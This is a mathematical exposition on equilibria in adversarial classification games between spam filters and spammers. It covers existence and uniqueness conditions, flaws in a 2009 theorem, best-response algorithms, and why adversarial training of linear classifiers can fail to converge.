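With Liu and Chawla's values, the left side of the condition is 0.25 and the right side is 0.087. The condition is still sufficient if only the spam messages shift, because fewer messages contribute to the curvature. In the zero-sum version of the game with separate changes and equal cost factors, the corresponding condition is ρ_L ρ_A > (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.35. This is the same threshold, because Brückner and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of each penalty.

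With the squared loss, the check is inconclusive under Liu and Chawla's constants. The objective is concave in α only when ‖w‖ is below about 0.71, but comparing the learner's objective with its value at w = 0 shows only that ‖w‖ is at most 1.41. Examining the best responses can sometimes settle such a case. In the earlier zero-sum example with J = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w² − ½(x − 1)², the curvature in x is w² − 1. The learner's best response x/(1 + x²) never exceeds ½ in absolute value, so the curvature there is at most −¾ and the game passes the test.

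### A hinge-loss game with no equilibrium

The kink in the hinge loss can destroy the equilibrium altogether. Take Liu and Chawla's model with a single spam message whose feature is 1, and let the adversary add a to it. With a weak penalty on the weight and a strong one on the shift, the objective is

J(w, a) = max(0, 1 − w(1 + a)) + 0.05w² − 2a².

Suppose the learner leads. If the adversary accepts zero loss, its best choice is a = 0, which costs it nothing. If it wants a positive loss, the best shift is a = −w/4, and the loss minus the adversary's penalty is then 1 − w + w²/8. The adversary takes the better of the two, so

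max_a J = 0.05w² + max(0, 1 − w + w²/8).

The learner minimizes this at w = 4 − 2√2 ≈ 1.172, where the second term has just reached zero. The min-max value is about 0.069.

Now suppose the adversary leads. The learner's penalty is so weak that it chooses w = 1/(1 + a), just enough to bring the score to 1 and the loss to zero. (It would stop short of a score of 1 if the adversary cut the feature by more than about 68%, but so large a cut costs the adversary far more than it gains.) This leaves

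min_w J = 0.05/(1 + a)² − 2a²,

which the adversary maximizes at a ≈ −0.027. The learner replies with w ≈ 1.028, and the max-min value is about 0.051.

A saddle point would make the two values equal, so there is none. If the players take turns, they go round in a circle:

1. The message is unaltered, and the learner chooses w = 1.
2. The adversary shifts the feature by −0.25, which raises the loss by more than the penalty.
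3. The learner raises the weight to 1.333 to bring the score back to 1.
4. A shift is now too expensive to be worthwhile, so the adversary restores the original message, and the learner returns to w = 1.

The proof fails at the step that requires the set of best responses to be convex. At w ≈ 1.172, the adversary is indifferent between a = 0 and a ≈ −0.293, which both give J ≈ 0.069. The point halfway between them lies at the kink and gives only J ≈ 0.026, so it is not a best response. The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but it has one if the adversary may randomize.

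A game can fail the test and still have an equilibrium. If the learner's penalty in this game is raised from 0.05w² to 0.5w², J still has its kink, but the learner now prefers a smaller weight and accepts some loss, which keeps both players away from the kink. The pair w = 0.8 and a = −0.2 is then a saddle point, with J = 0.6. In this example, saddle points exist whenever the coefficient of w² is at least about 0.30.

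One can also keep the original penalties and replace the hinge loss with the logistic loss. J is then concave in a as long as |w| is below 4, and the learner's best responses never exceed 3.73. The game therefore has a saddle point, at w ≈ 1.650 and a ≈ −0.073. This is the simplest repair for a zero-sum game of this kind, and one can check in advance, with the inequality for λλ′, whether the penalties are strong enough to guarantee that it works.

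### When one player moves first

A Stackelberg equilibrium can exist under weaker conditions, because only the leader has to anticipate the other player. The proof needs neither convexity nor a fixed point. Suppose the learner leads, both choice sets are compact and both costs are continuous. Then the adversary has at least one best response to every w. The set of pairs (w, D) in which D is a best response to w is closed, by the same limit argument as in Kakutani's theorem, and it is compact because it lies in a compact set. The learner's cost therefore has a minimum on this set, and a pair that attains it is a Stackelberg equilibrium, provided the adversary breaks ties in the learner's favour.

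*Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves a version of this result for players who randomize over finitely many actions and care about risk. An "optimistic" equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, always exists, but a "pessimistic" one, in which the follower breaks ties against the leader, may not.

The pessimistic version of the word-deletion game has no equilibrium. The spammer keeps the word if w is below 0.4, deletes it if w is above 0.4, and is indifferent at exactly 0.4. While the word is present, the learner's cost falls as w rises towards 0.4. If the spammer keeps the word when indifferent, the cost at 0.4 is 0.26, its lowest possible value, and the game has a Stackelberg equilibrium even though it has no Nash equilibrium. But if the spammer deletes the word when indifferent, the cost at 0.4 jumps to 0.58. The learner then has no best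 weight, because any weight just under 0.4 can be improved by moving it slightly closer to 0.4.

In practice the learner loses little, since w = 0.39 already lowers its cost to about 0.262. *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider* (2026) proves a general result of this type for a security game. An exact equilibrium exists when ties favour the leader, and when they don't, an approximate equilibrium exists for any chosen margin of error.

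*Pure or Unstable* (2026) points out that tie-breaking makes no difference to the leader in zero-sum games. The follower's best responses all give it the same payoff, so they also give the leader the same cost. In the hinge-loss game, the learner can therefore commit to w ≈ 1.172 and guarantee a cost of at most 0.069, without knowing which of the two best shifts the adversary will pick.

Brückner and Scheffer define their Stackelberg equilibrium pessimistically: the learner assumes the adversary will choose whichever of its best responses is worst for the learner. But they give the adversary a convex loss and a squared-distance penalty, which make its cost strictly convex in the changed descriptions. The adversary therefore has only one best response to each w. Because this response varies continuously with w and the learner's regularizer rules out very large weights, the learner's problem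 has a solution.

The missing convexity matters most for neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in the weights. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists when the network moves first. Their networks have fixed width and depth, with weights confined to a box, and the adversary can change each input by a limited distance. The equilibrium weights are also the solution of adversarial training, the standard method of training a network on the most damaging allowed version of each input. So a best set of weights exists, but a training algorithm may still stop at a worse one.

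*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies people who alter their features under the influence of biases such as loss aversion. It states that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists if the sets of features and classifier parameters are compact and the relevant functions are continuous. The proof treats the classifier's expected loss as continuous after people have responded to it. This is true if everyone has a single best response, but with ties the response can jump, as it does in the word-deletion game. The paper's formal definition of equilibrium also compares classifiers while holding the altered features fixed, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The proof does not establish this condition because its minimization lets people respond to each classifier.

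## Checking that there is only one equilibrium

A game that passes the existence test can still have several equilibria. Take the learner from the earlier examples and a spam message that uses a telltale word six times. The spammer has the linear loss and a weak penalty on changes:

θ_L = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w²,

θ_A = wx + 0.05(x − 6)².

The best responses are w = x/(1 + x²) and x = 6 − 10w. Combining them gives x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 0, or (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) = 0, so there are three equilibria.

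| w | x | Learner's cost | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

If the spammer cuts the word count to 1, the learner needs a large weight to catch the message, and that large weight makes cutting so far worthwhile. If the spammer cuts only to 3, a small weight is enough, and the spammer has little reason to cut further.

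Both players prefer the equilibrium at x = 3. In *Prediction Games*, Brückner (2012) plots a similar game with three equilibria, one of which gives both players a higher cost than another. But players who cannot communicate have no way to agree on the better equilibrium. If the learner plays 0.3 and the spammer plays 1, the learner's cost is 0.29, more than in any equilibrium. If the learner plays 0.5 and the spammer plays 3, the spammer's cost is 1.95, also more than in any equilibrium.

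The damage here is small, but it can be as large as one likes. Change the original feature to 23.1 and the penalty to (x − 23.1)²/88.4, and the equilibria are at x = 1, 1.1 and 21. If the learner plays for the first and the spammer for the last, the learner's cost is about 45 instead of at most 0.25, and the spammer's is about 10.5 instead of at most 6. (The filter still blocks the message, but the squared loss penalizes its score of 10.5.)

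Having several equilibria is also a nuisance for someone who only wants to train a filter, because the classifier they get may depend on where the algorithm started.

### Rosen's condition

Rosen found a condition that rules this out. It starts by stacking the slopes of the two costs into one vector,

g(w, x) = (r_L ∂θ_L/∂w, r_A ∂θ_A/∂x),

where r_L and r_A are positive constants. This vector is called the pseudo-gradient, because its entries come from two different functions. The game has at most one equilibrium if g is strictly monotone, which means that for any two different pairs of choices u and v,

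(g(u) − g(v)) · (u − v) > 0.

To see why, suppose u and v were two different equilibria. At u, neither player can lower its cost by moving towards v, so g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0. For the same reason, g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

The constants r_L and r_A don't affect the equilibria, because multiplying a player's cost by a positive constant doesn't change its best responses. But their choice matters when checking the inequality, which may hold for one ratio of the constants and fail for another.

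In practice one checks the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of g. If J is positive definite everywhere, meaning that t·Jt > 0 for every nonzero vector t, then g is strictly monotone. With one weight and one feature, J has the rows (a, p) and (q, b), and it is positive definite when a and b are positive and

ab > ((p + q)/2)².

Here a and b are the curvatures of each player's cost in its own choice, while p and q measure how much each player's slope changes when the other player moves. At the middle equilibrium of the example, with both constants equal to 1, a = 5, b = 0.1, p = 0.6 and q = 1. The left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.64, so the condition fails. It also fails for any other choice of constants, because a positive definite matrix has a positive determinant, and ab − pq is −0.1.

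In a zero-sum game q = −p, so the right side is zero and the players' own curvatures are enough to ensure a single equilibrium. With separate cost functions, there can be several equilibria even when each cost is strictly convex in the player's own choice, as in the example, which has three. Rosen's theorem covers what the 1965 abstract calls "strictly concave" games, but the strictness has to hold for the two players jointly, which game theorists call diagonal strict concavity. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends this notion to give another sufficient condition.

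### The theorem of 2012

Brückner and colleagues apply Rosen's condition to the game in which the adversary changes each message separately. They first split the adversary into n players, each of whom controls one message and bears the adversary's whole cost. The equilibria stay the same because the cost is smooth and convex, so if no change to a single message lowers it, no combination of changes does either.

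The split game has n + 1 constants to choose instead of two. Brückner and colleagues set the learner's constant to 1 and the constant for message i to rᵢ = c_L,i / c_A,i, which replaces the adversary's cost factor for each message with the learner's. They then write J as the sum of three matrices and look for conditions under which none of the three contributes a negative amount to t·Jt and at least one contributes a positive amount. Let t₀ be a change in the weights and tᵢ a change in message i.

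**Curvature of the losses.** The change in the weights alters the score of message i by s_w = t₀·ẋᵢ, and the change in the message alters it by s_x = tᵢ·w. The first matrix contributes

c_L,i (s_w + s_x)(ℓ″_L s_w + ℓ″_A s_x)

for each message. If the two losses have the same curvature ℓ″, this is c_L,i ℓ″ (s_w + s_x)², which is never negative. If the curvatures differ, some values of s_w and s_x make it negative. Even with equal curvatures it can be zero, because the two changes may cancel in the score, so the regularizers have to do the rest.

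**Slopes of the losses.** Let λ_L and λ_A be the smallest curvatures of the two regularizers, before multiplication by ρ_L and ρ_A. The second matrix contributes

ρ_L λ_L ‖t₀‖² + ρ_A λ_A Σᵢ rᵢ‖tᵢ‖² + Σᵢ c_L,i (ℓ′_L,i + ℓ′_A,i) t₀·tᵢ.

The last sum can be negative. With the worst possible choice of every tᵢ, what remains is

[ ρ_L λ_L − Σᵢ c_L,i c_A,i (ℓ′_L,i + ℓ′_A,i)² / (4 ρ_A λ_A) ] ‖t₀‖²,

which is positive if the regularization is strong enough.

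The third matrix contains the regularizers' curvature above its minimum value. It is zero for squared-distance penalties. For other penalties, it can cause a problem only if the penalty links different messages and the constants rᵢ are unequal.

The theorem follows. Given the assumptions of the existence lemma, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if

- the two losses have equal curvature: ℓ″_L(z, y) = ℓ″_A(z, y) for every score and label
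- the product of the regularization strengths is large enough: ρ_L ρ_A > τ² (c_L·c_A) / (λ_L λ_A), where τ is the largest possible value of ½|ℓ′_L + ℓ′_A| and c_L·c_A is the sum of the products c_L,i c_A,i
- either both players have the same cost factor for each message, or the slope of the penalty for changing one message doesn't depend on the changes to the others

It makes sense that only the product of the two strengths matters. Measuring the features in different units raises one strength and lowers the other by the same factor, so the product stays the same.

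The example with three equilibria fails the first condition, because the squared loss is curved and the linear loss is not. The linear loss from the 2011 Stackelberg paper also fails it when the learner uses the logistic loss.

*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) applies the same method to several learners who face one attacker. The learners fit linear regressions simultaneously, and the attacker then sends the same altered data to all of them. Tong and colleagues replace each learner's cost with a simpler upper bound, write the Jacobian as the sum of one positive definite matrix and three positive semidefinite ones, and conclude that the learners have a unique equilibrium in this simplified game, though not necessarily in the original.

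### The error in the 2009 theorem

The theorem in Brückner and Scheffer's 2009 paper had much weaker assumptions. It required convex, twice differentiable losses, one rising with the score and the other falling, and strictly convex regularizers of any strength. In the proof, they also split the Jacobian, but they used the signs of the parts' eigenvalues to conclude that the whole matrix was positive definite.

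That inference works for symmetric matrices, but the Jacobian of a game is generally not symmetric. The matrices with rows (1, 4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (4, 1) both have 1 as their only eigenvalue, but their sum has rows (2, 4), (4, 2) and eigenvalues 6 and −2. Neither matrix is positive definite, since t·Jt = −2 when J is either matrix and t = (1, −1).

In the notation of the two-by-two case, the eigenvalues depend on the product pq, but positive definiteness depends on the sum p + q. When one loss rises and the other falls, the product of their slopes is never positive, so the eigenvalues show no problem however weak the regularizers are, even though the sum of the slopes can be large. This is why the 2009 theorem has no lower bound on the regularization. The same mistake with the second derivatives explains why the theorem doesn't require equal curvature.

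Kanzow objected to the proof of the 2009 theorem, but the theorem itself is also false. One counterexample has a single spam message with x = 4.5. The learner has the logistic loss with ρ_L = 0.01, and the adversary has the mirrored loss log(1 + e^z) with ρ_A = 1. The weight and the feature are restricted to the range from −10 to 10, which makes the choice sets compact. This game meets every assumption of the theorem but has three equilibria.

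| w | x | Score | Learner's cost | Adversary's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 0.356 | 10.58 |
| 4.07 | 0.67 | 2.74 | 0.145 | 10.13 |
| 1.87 | 2.64 | 4.94 | 0.025 | 6.68 |

The losses have equal curvature, so the trouble comes entirely from the weak regularization.

### Nash logistic regression and the Nash support vector machine

Nash logistic regression satisfies the first condition because the curvature of the logistic loss is the same at z and −z. Its penalties are squared distances, which satisfy the third, with λ_L = 1 and λ_A = 1/n. For a spam message the players' slopes partly cancel, and half their sum is always less than ½ in size. For a legitimate message both players want a low score, so the slopes add up and half their sum can approach 1. Hence τ is below 1, and the equilibrium is unique if

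ρ_L ρ_A ≥ n (c_L·c_A).

With equal cost factors of 1/n, the right side is 1, so the learner's regularization strength must be at least 1 divided by the adversary's, or ρ_L ≥ 1/ρ_A. If ρ_A = 8, the value Brückner and colleagues use in their later spam experiments with this model, ρ_L must be at least 0.125. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of messages or features.

The right side is also 1 if only one of the players weights all messages equally. It grows when both concentrate their weight on the same few messages. Suppose there are 400 messages and both players put half their total weight on the same ten. The right side is then about 10, so the learner needs roughly ten times as much regularization for the same guarantee.

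If the adversary can't change legitimate mail, a weaker bound is enough. Only spam then enters the sum in the second matrix, and τ is at most ½. With equal cost factors, ρ_L ρ_A needs only to be at least a quarter of the share of spam in the data, or 1/8 if half the messages are spam.

The logistic loss has a practical drawback. Its slope is never exactly zero, so every training message contributes to the weights. The ordinary support vector machine ignores messages that it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, but the theorem excludes its hinge loss. For the Nash support vector machine, Brückner and colleagues use a smooth substitute that they call the trigonometric loss. With a smoothness factor s > 0, it is

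- −yz if yz < −s
- (s − yz)/2 − (s/π) cos(πyz/2s) if yz is between −s and s
- 0 if yz > s

The classifier's loss falls in a straight line, bends smoothly around a score of zero and is flat afterwards. The adversary's loss is again the mirror image. The bound is the same as for Nash logistic regression, except that the inequality is strict because τ can equal 1. The bound doesn't depend on s, so a sharper bend doesn't make the condition for uniqueness harder to meet.

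The position of the bend matters because a loss that depends only on yz has the same curvature as its mirror image only if that curvature is symmetric around zero. Brückner and colleagues write that all such losses have this property, and give the hinge loss as an example. But the hinge loss bends at yz = 1 and its mirror image at yz = −1, so smoothing each one where it bends would violate the first condition. The trigonometric loss avoids this problem because it bends at zero.

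### How far the bound can be broken

The bound is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. (Brückner's thesis calls it necessary at one point, which is a slip.) The one-message logistic game shows how much room there can be. Its two equilibrium equations combine into one equation for the score z,

x₀/√ρ_L = √(z(1 + e^z)) + e^z √z / (ρ_L ρ_A (1 + e^z)^{3/2}),

where x₀ is the original feature. There can be a second solution only if the right side falls somewhere as z rises, and that happens only if ρ_L ρ_A is below about 0.020. The general bound asks for 1, fifty times as much.

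Brückner and colleagues tested whether there is only one equilibrium on real email by running their algorithms from different starting points. In each of 10 repetitions, they drew 400 emails, ran one solver from a random starting point until it converged, ran a second solver on the same emails from another starting point, and measured the distance between the two weight vectors. They did this for adversary strengths of 1, 4, 16 and 64, with learner strengths from twice the bound down to a small fraction of it.

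When the bound held, the two solvers always reached the same equilibrium, up to numerical accuracy. They also did so when the learner's strength was half or a quarter of what the bound requires. Below a quarter, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

It isn't clear how far below. The paper's text gives the factors as 8 and 16, but the figure's legend lists learner strengths of 1/16 and 1/64 of the bound. The thesis repeats both versions. If the legend is right, the experiment has no data between a factor of 4, where everything worked, and a factor of 16.

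Agreement between ten pairs of runs is also fairly weak evidence that there is only one equilibrium. If 5% of starting points led to a second equilibrium, ten comparisons would miss it more than a third of the time. Brückner and colleagues acknowledge that a second equilibrium may exist but be hard to find. A run that fails to converge doesn't prove that there are several equilibria either, because the convergence guarantees for both solvers rely on the same condition, that the Jacobian is positive definite.

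### Games that fail the conditions

Equal curvature is the hardest condition to defend, since nothing about a real spammer suggests that its loss should curve exactly like the filter's. Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016), in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, do without it. Their players choose probability distributions, but the algebra also works for definite choices. With one weight and one feature, it is enough that

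(smallest a) × (smallest b) > largest ((p + q)/2)²,

where each term ranges over all the choices open to the players.

The earlier simultaneous game with θ_L = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w² and θ_A = wx + ½(x − 1)² fails the equal-curvature condition but passes this test. The best responses keep w between 0 and ½ and x between ½ and 1. Over these ranges, a is at least 1.25, b is 1, and (p + q)/2 equals wx, which is at most ½, so the left side of the inequality is at least 1.25 and the right side is at most 0.25. With thousands of features, the inequality is much harder to satisfy because its right side grows with the size of the weights and messages, which the 2012 bound leaves out.

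Rota Bulò and colleagues note that the guarantee of a single equilibrium is lost if the classifier's score includes a constant b that the learner's regularizer doesn't penalize, as in standard support vector machines. They suggest dropping b or adding a small penalty (ε/2)b². Under the 2012 conditions, any positive ε is enough, because the adversary cannot alter b and the troublesome sum of slopes doesn't involve it. Nash logistic regression doesn't need the penalty, since the curvature of its loss is never zero. With the trigonometric loss, if no score lies within the bend, b may be able to change slightly without changing the learner's objective.

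Rota Bulò and colleagues leave the constant unpenalized in their own model and argue against forcing uniqueness. Meeting a bound of this kind requires raising ρ_L or ρ_A. A larger ρ_L restricts the classifier, and a larger ρ_A describes an adversary who changes the data less. In either case, Rota Bulò and colleagues expect the learner to draw a looser boundary around the legitimate class, which makes evasion easier. They support this with a two-dimensional illustration but don't compare versions of the same game with and without a unique equilibrium.

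The argument is persuasive for ρ_A, which is supposed to describe the adversary. Raising it so that the uniqueness theorem applies means solving a game against a weaker spammer than the real one. The learner can choose ρ_L freely, so it is reasonable to try the value that guarantees uniqueness and keep it if the filter performs about as well. If the filter performs clearly worse, the alternative is to use a smaller ρ_L with many restarts, which may miss a second equilibrium.

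## Solving by letting the players respond in turn

The most direct way to look for an equilibrium is to let the players take turns. The learner fits its weights to the current data, the adversary finds the best change against those weights, and the two repeat these steps. If both choices stop changing, each is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work relied on random search. Kantarcioglu and colleagues used simulated annealing, and Liu and Chawla's 2009 workshop paper used a genetic algorithm. Convex losses made it possible to use standard optimization methods instead.

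### Liu and Chawla's algorithm

Algorithm 1 in Liu and Chawla's 2010 article is for the zero-sum game in which the adversary adds a single shift α to its messages. It works roughly like this:

1. Fit the weights w to the unaltered data, and set a running total of the shifts to zero.
2. With w fixed, find the shift α that maximizes J.
3. With that shift fixed, find the weights that minimize J.
4. If the adversary's payoff has risen, add the shift to the running total and go back to step 2.
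5. Otherwise stop, and return the weights and the running total.

Steps 2 and 3 each use a trust-region method, which approximates the objective by a quadratic function near the current point and optimizes that approximation inside a small ball, the trust region. The ball grows for the next step if the approximation predicted the change in the objective well, and shrinks otherwise.

This suits the learner, whose problem is convex. The adversary's problem may have several local maxima, and a trust-region method can stop at one that isn't the highest. In the hinge-loss game without an equilibrium, suppose the learner chooses w = 1.1. The unaltered message has a score of 1.1 and incurs no loss, so a small shift is penalized without producing any loss. A solver that starts from the unaltered message therefore stays there, with J ≈ 0.061, although a shift of −0.275 would give J ≈ 0.112.

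The stopping rule is also weak, because the adversary's payoff can stop rising either when the players have reached an equilibrium or when they are cycling. A better rule compares J just after the adversary's turn with J just after the learner's turn. The first value is the most the adversary can get against the current weights, so it is never below the min-max value. The second is never above the max-min value. If the game has a saddle point, its value lies between the two, so the search can stop when they are close enough.

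In the earlier game with J = ½(1 − wx)² + ½w² − ½(x − 1)², this happens quickly. The learner starts with w = 0.5 and J = 0.25. The adversary cuts the feature x to 0.667, which raises J to 0.2917. The learner then changes w to 0.462, which lowers J to 0.2906, and the adversary's next reply raises it to 0.2907. After two turns each, the players know the value of the game to about three decimal places.

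The same run shows that step 5 should return the adversary's latest shift instead of the running total. The first three shifts, each measured from the original message, are −0.333, −0.316 and −0.318. They are approaching the equilibrium shift, but their sum is −0.967, which would leave a feature of 0.033 instead of 0.682. The learner has fitted its weights to the latest shift alone, so those weights don't match the running total.

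### Checking the printed result

Liu and Chawla give a table of an eight-step run on synthetic data. In the last row, the weights have a length of about 0.44 and the shift has a length of about 2.81, and a reader can check this pair without the data.

With the hinge loss, λ′ = ½ and C′ = 1/n, the adversary's best shift is −(m/n)w, where m is the number of shifted messages that incur a loss after the shift. Since m can't exceed n, a best response is never longer than w, but the printed shift is more than six times as long as w.

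The adversary would do much better by leaving the data alone. Undoing the shift removes a penalty of ½ × 2.81² ≈ 3.95. Undoing it also lowers the average hinge loss by at most 0.44 × 2.81 ≈ 1.24, because no score changes by more than the length of w times the length of the shift. The adversary therefore gains at least 2.7, so the printed pair is not an equilibrium of the stated objective.

The running total is the likely cause. Eight shifts of about 0.35 each would add up to 2.81, and a shift of 0.35 is a possible best response to weights of length 0.44. The weights may therefore be close to equilibrium weights. To check this, a user can discard the returned shift, compute the best response to the returned weights, refit the weights to that response and see whether they change.

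### When taking turns converges

Write f(x) for the learner's best response to a feature x, and g(w) for the adversary's best response to a weight w. One full round turns w into f(g(w)). If w is a small distance e from its equilibrium value, the distance after one round is about

f′(x\*) g′(w\*) e.

Players who start near the equilibrium converge to it if the product of the two slopes is less than 1 in absolute value, and move away from it if the absolute value is greater than 1.

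Take the game in which the order of moves gave three different outcomes, where f(x) = x/(1 + x²) and g(w) = 1 − w. Starting from the unaltered message, the learner's weights are

0.5, 0.4, 0.441, 0.426, 0.432, …

and they approach the simultaneous equilibrium at 0.430. The slopes there are about 0.385 and −1. Each round therefore reduces the error to about 38% of its previous size and reverses its sign, which is why the weights fall alternately above and below 0.430. Each additional correct decimal place takes two or three rounds.

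With many weights and messages, the slopes become matrices, and every eigenvalue of their product must be less than 1 in absolute value. *Linearly Coupled Communication Games* (2009) uses the same test for users of a shared network whose best responses are linear. In that case, passing the test is both necessary and sufficient for convergence. *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium* (2023) explains that when responses are nonlinear, passing the test guarantees convergence only from points near the equilibrium.

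When there are several equilibria, the starting point affects which one the players reach. In the spam example with equilibria at x = 1, 2 and 3, the products of the slopes are 0, 1.2 and 0.8. The middle equilibrium is unstable, so players who take turns will almost never reach it. If they start from the original message, with x = 6, they end up at x = 3, the equilibrium that both prefer. If they start between 0.5 and 2, they end up at x = 1.

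A stronger condition guarantees convergence from every starting point. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best Response Maps* (2026) considers a player who doesn't know the other's cost function but knows how the other will respond. In terms of the classification game, let μ be the smallest curvature of the learner's cost in its own weights. Let L₁₂ limit how fast the slope of that cost changes when the data change, and let L₂ limit how fast the adversary's best response changes with the weights. The paper proves that the equilibrium is unique if

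μ > L₁₂ L₂.

The learner's best response then changes by at most L₁₂/μ times the change in the data, so runs from any two starting points get closer together each round. In the example, μ is at least 1.25 and L₁₂ and L₂ are both 1, so each round shrinks the error by at least a fifth, wherever the players start.

### A unique equilibrium that the players never reach

A unique equilibrium does not guarantee that the players converge to it. In the notation of Rosen's condition, the product of the slopes is pq/(ab), so the players converge locally if ab > |pq|. If p and q have the same sign, Rosen's condition, ab > ((p + q)/2)², implies this inequality. If they have opposite signs, as in every zero-sum game, p + q can be close to zero while |pq| is large, so Rosen's condition can hold even when ab > |pq| does not.

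Suppose the learner just wants a high score for a spam message and the spammer wants a low one:

θ_L = −wx + 0.25w²,

θ_A = wx + ½(x − 1)².

The classifier's best response is w = 2x, and the adversary's is x = 1 − w. The game satisfies Rosen's condition, and its only equilibrium is at w = 2/3 and x = 1/3. But if the players take turns responding, starting from x = 1, the weights are 2, −2, 6, −10 and so on. The product of the slopes is −2, so the distance from the equilibrium doubles every round.

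The hinge-loss game has no equilibrium, so the players keep cycling between (w, a) = (1, −0.25) and (1.333, 0). J is 0.175 just after the adversary shifts the message and 0.089 just after the adversary restores it. Liu and Chawla's rule would stop the search within a few rounds, since the payoff can't keep rising on a cycle, and the algorithm would wrongly return a pair as an equilibrium.

### Adversarial training as a sequence of best responses

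Adversarial training also alternates between attacking the current classifier and refitting it. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game that has a good equilibrium.

In their zero-sum game, the learner minimizes the expected hinge loss plus (λ/2) w·w. The adversary may change every feature of every instance, in both classes, by up to ε without penalty. Feature i has an average of μᵢ in the positive class and −μᵢ in the negative class, and the features are independent given the label. Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust (here, "weak") if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, meaning the adversary can move its average to zero or past it.

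Against a linear classifier, the adversary does the most damage by changing feature i by −yε sign(wᵢ), which lowers the score of every positive instance and raises the score of every negative instance as far as it can. This change depends on the label and the sign of the weight, but not on the instance's features.

When the players respond in turn, the weight on a weak feature switches sign. If the weight is positive, the adversary shifts the feature's average in the positive class from μᵢ to μᵢ − ε, which is negative, so the learner gives the feature a negative weight or zero. If the new weight is negative, the adversary shifts the average to μᵢ + ε instead, and the learner returns to a positive weight or zero.

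One feature is enough to show this. Let the feature be 0.5 for spam and −0.5 for legitimate mail, with ε = 1 and λ = 1.

| Round | Feature for spam | Learner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.667 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

From here on, rounds 3 and 4 repeat forever. In every even round, the learner has a classifier that gets all unaltered messages wrong.

To prove that the weights don't converge, one also has to show that the weights on weak features don't shrink to zero. Balcan and colleagues do this for data with one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, and many weak ones with averages below ε/2. If there are enough weak features and λ is large enough, at least a fixed share of the squared weights always falls on the weak features, and the length of the whole weight vector stays above a positive constant. Since the weights on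 weak features keep switching sign without shrinking to zero, w can't converge.

### The equilibrium that adversarial training misses

The game nevertheless has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Balcan and colleagues construct it by having the adversary shift each strong feature by the full ε against the label, but each weak feature only by its own average. The weak features then average zero in both classes and carry no information about the label, so the learner sets their weights to zero and avoids the penalty. Changes to the weak features then have no effect on the loss, so the adversary has no reason to change them further.

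In the equilibrium of the one-feature example, the adversary shifts spam from 0.5 to 0 and the learner chooses w = 0. Adversarial training misses this equilibrium because its adversary uses the full ε whenever a weight is nonzero. The equilibrium requires a smaller shift, which is a best response only because the adversary is indifferent among shifts when w = 0.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium gives weak features zero weight and that all equilibria have the same w. The second result follows because, in a zero-sum game, combining the adversary's part of one equilibrium with the learner's part of another leaves the value unchanged. If two equilibria had different weight vectors, both vectors would therefore be best responses to the same data. But the regularizer makes the learner's objective strictly convex, so the learner has only one best response.

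This game fails the existence test but still has an equilibrium because of the assumptions about symmetric averages and independent features. The result doesn't apply to data in which weak features are correlated, as words in an email usually are. If every feature is weak, the classifier's weights are all zero, which makes it useless.

### Substituting the attack

Since the worst change has a formula, the learner can put it directly into its own objective and minimize over w alone:

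average of max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|) + (λ/2) w·w.

The term ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| is the most the adversary can subtract from an instance's margin. The objective is convex, so a standard solver can find the minimum without having the players take turns. Balcan and colleagues call this procedure optimal adversarial training.

The substitution solves the min-max problem, in which the learner leads. Because this game has a saddle point, the resulting weights are also the Nash weights. In the one-feature example, the objective is max(0, 1 − 0.5w + |w|) + ½w², which is lowest at w = 0. However, the procedure doesn't find the adversary's part of the equilibrium. The formula gives no shift where a weight is zero, and the learner's best response to an unaltered feature is again a weight of 0.5.

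The learner here accounts for the adversary's reaction while choosing its weights, because increasing |wᵢ| also increases the term ε Σᵢ|wᵢ|. In ordinary adversarial training, the learner takes turns with the adversary and sees only the last attack, which was aimed at its previous weights.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on synthetic data with one feature that matches the label 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones. The weak features had an average and standard deviation of 0.01, and the adversary could change each feature by 0.02. The classifier from ordinary adversarial training labeled all the unaltered test data correctly, but its robust accuracy, the share of test cases that no allowed change can turn into a mistake, was zero. The classifier from optimal adversarial training scored 70% on both measures, as expected of one that relies on the strong feature.

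The weights in ordinary training kept fluctuating, while those in optimal training were steadier. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, because with λ = 0.01 and the variance of the strong feature included, its condition would require p to be negative. The experiment therefore suggests that non-convergence is more common than the theorem guarantees.

A second experiment used images of handwritten zeros and ones, where the features aren't independent. Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers for 50 rounds, with five gradient steps per round. When the adversary could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 80% with optimal training and 20% with ordinary training. With changes of up to three eighths of the range, the figures were about 50% and zero. At half the range, robust accuracy was zero with both methods.

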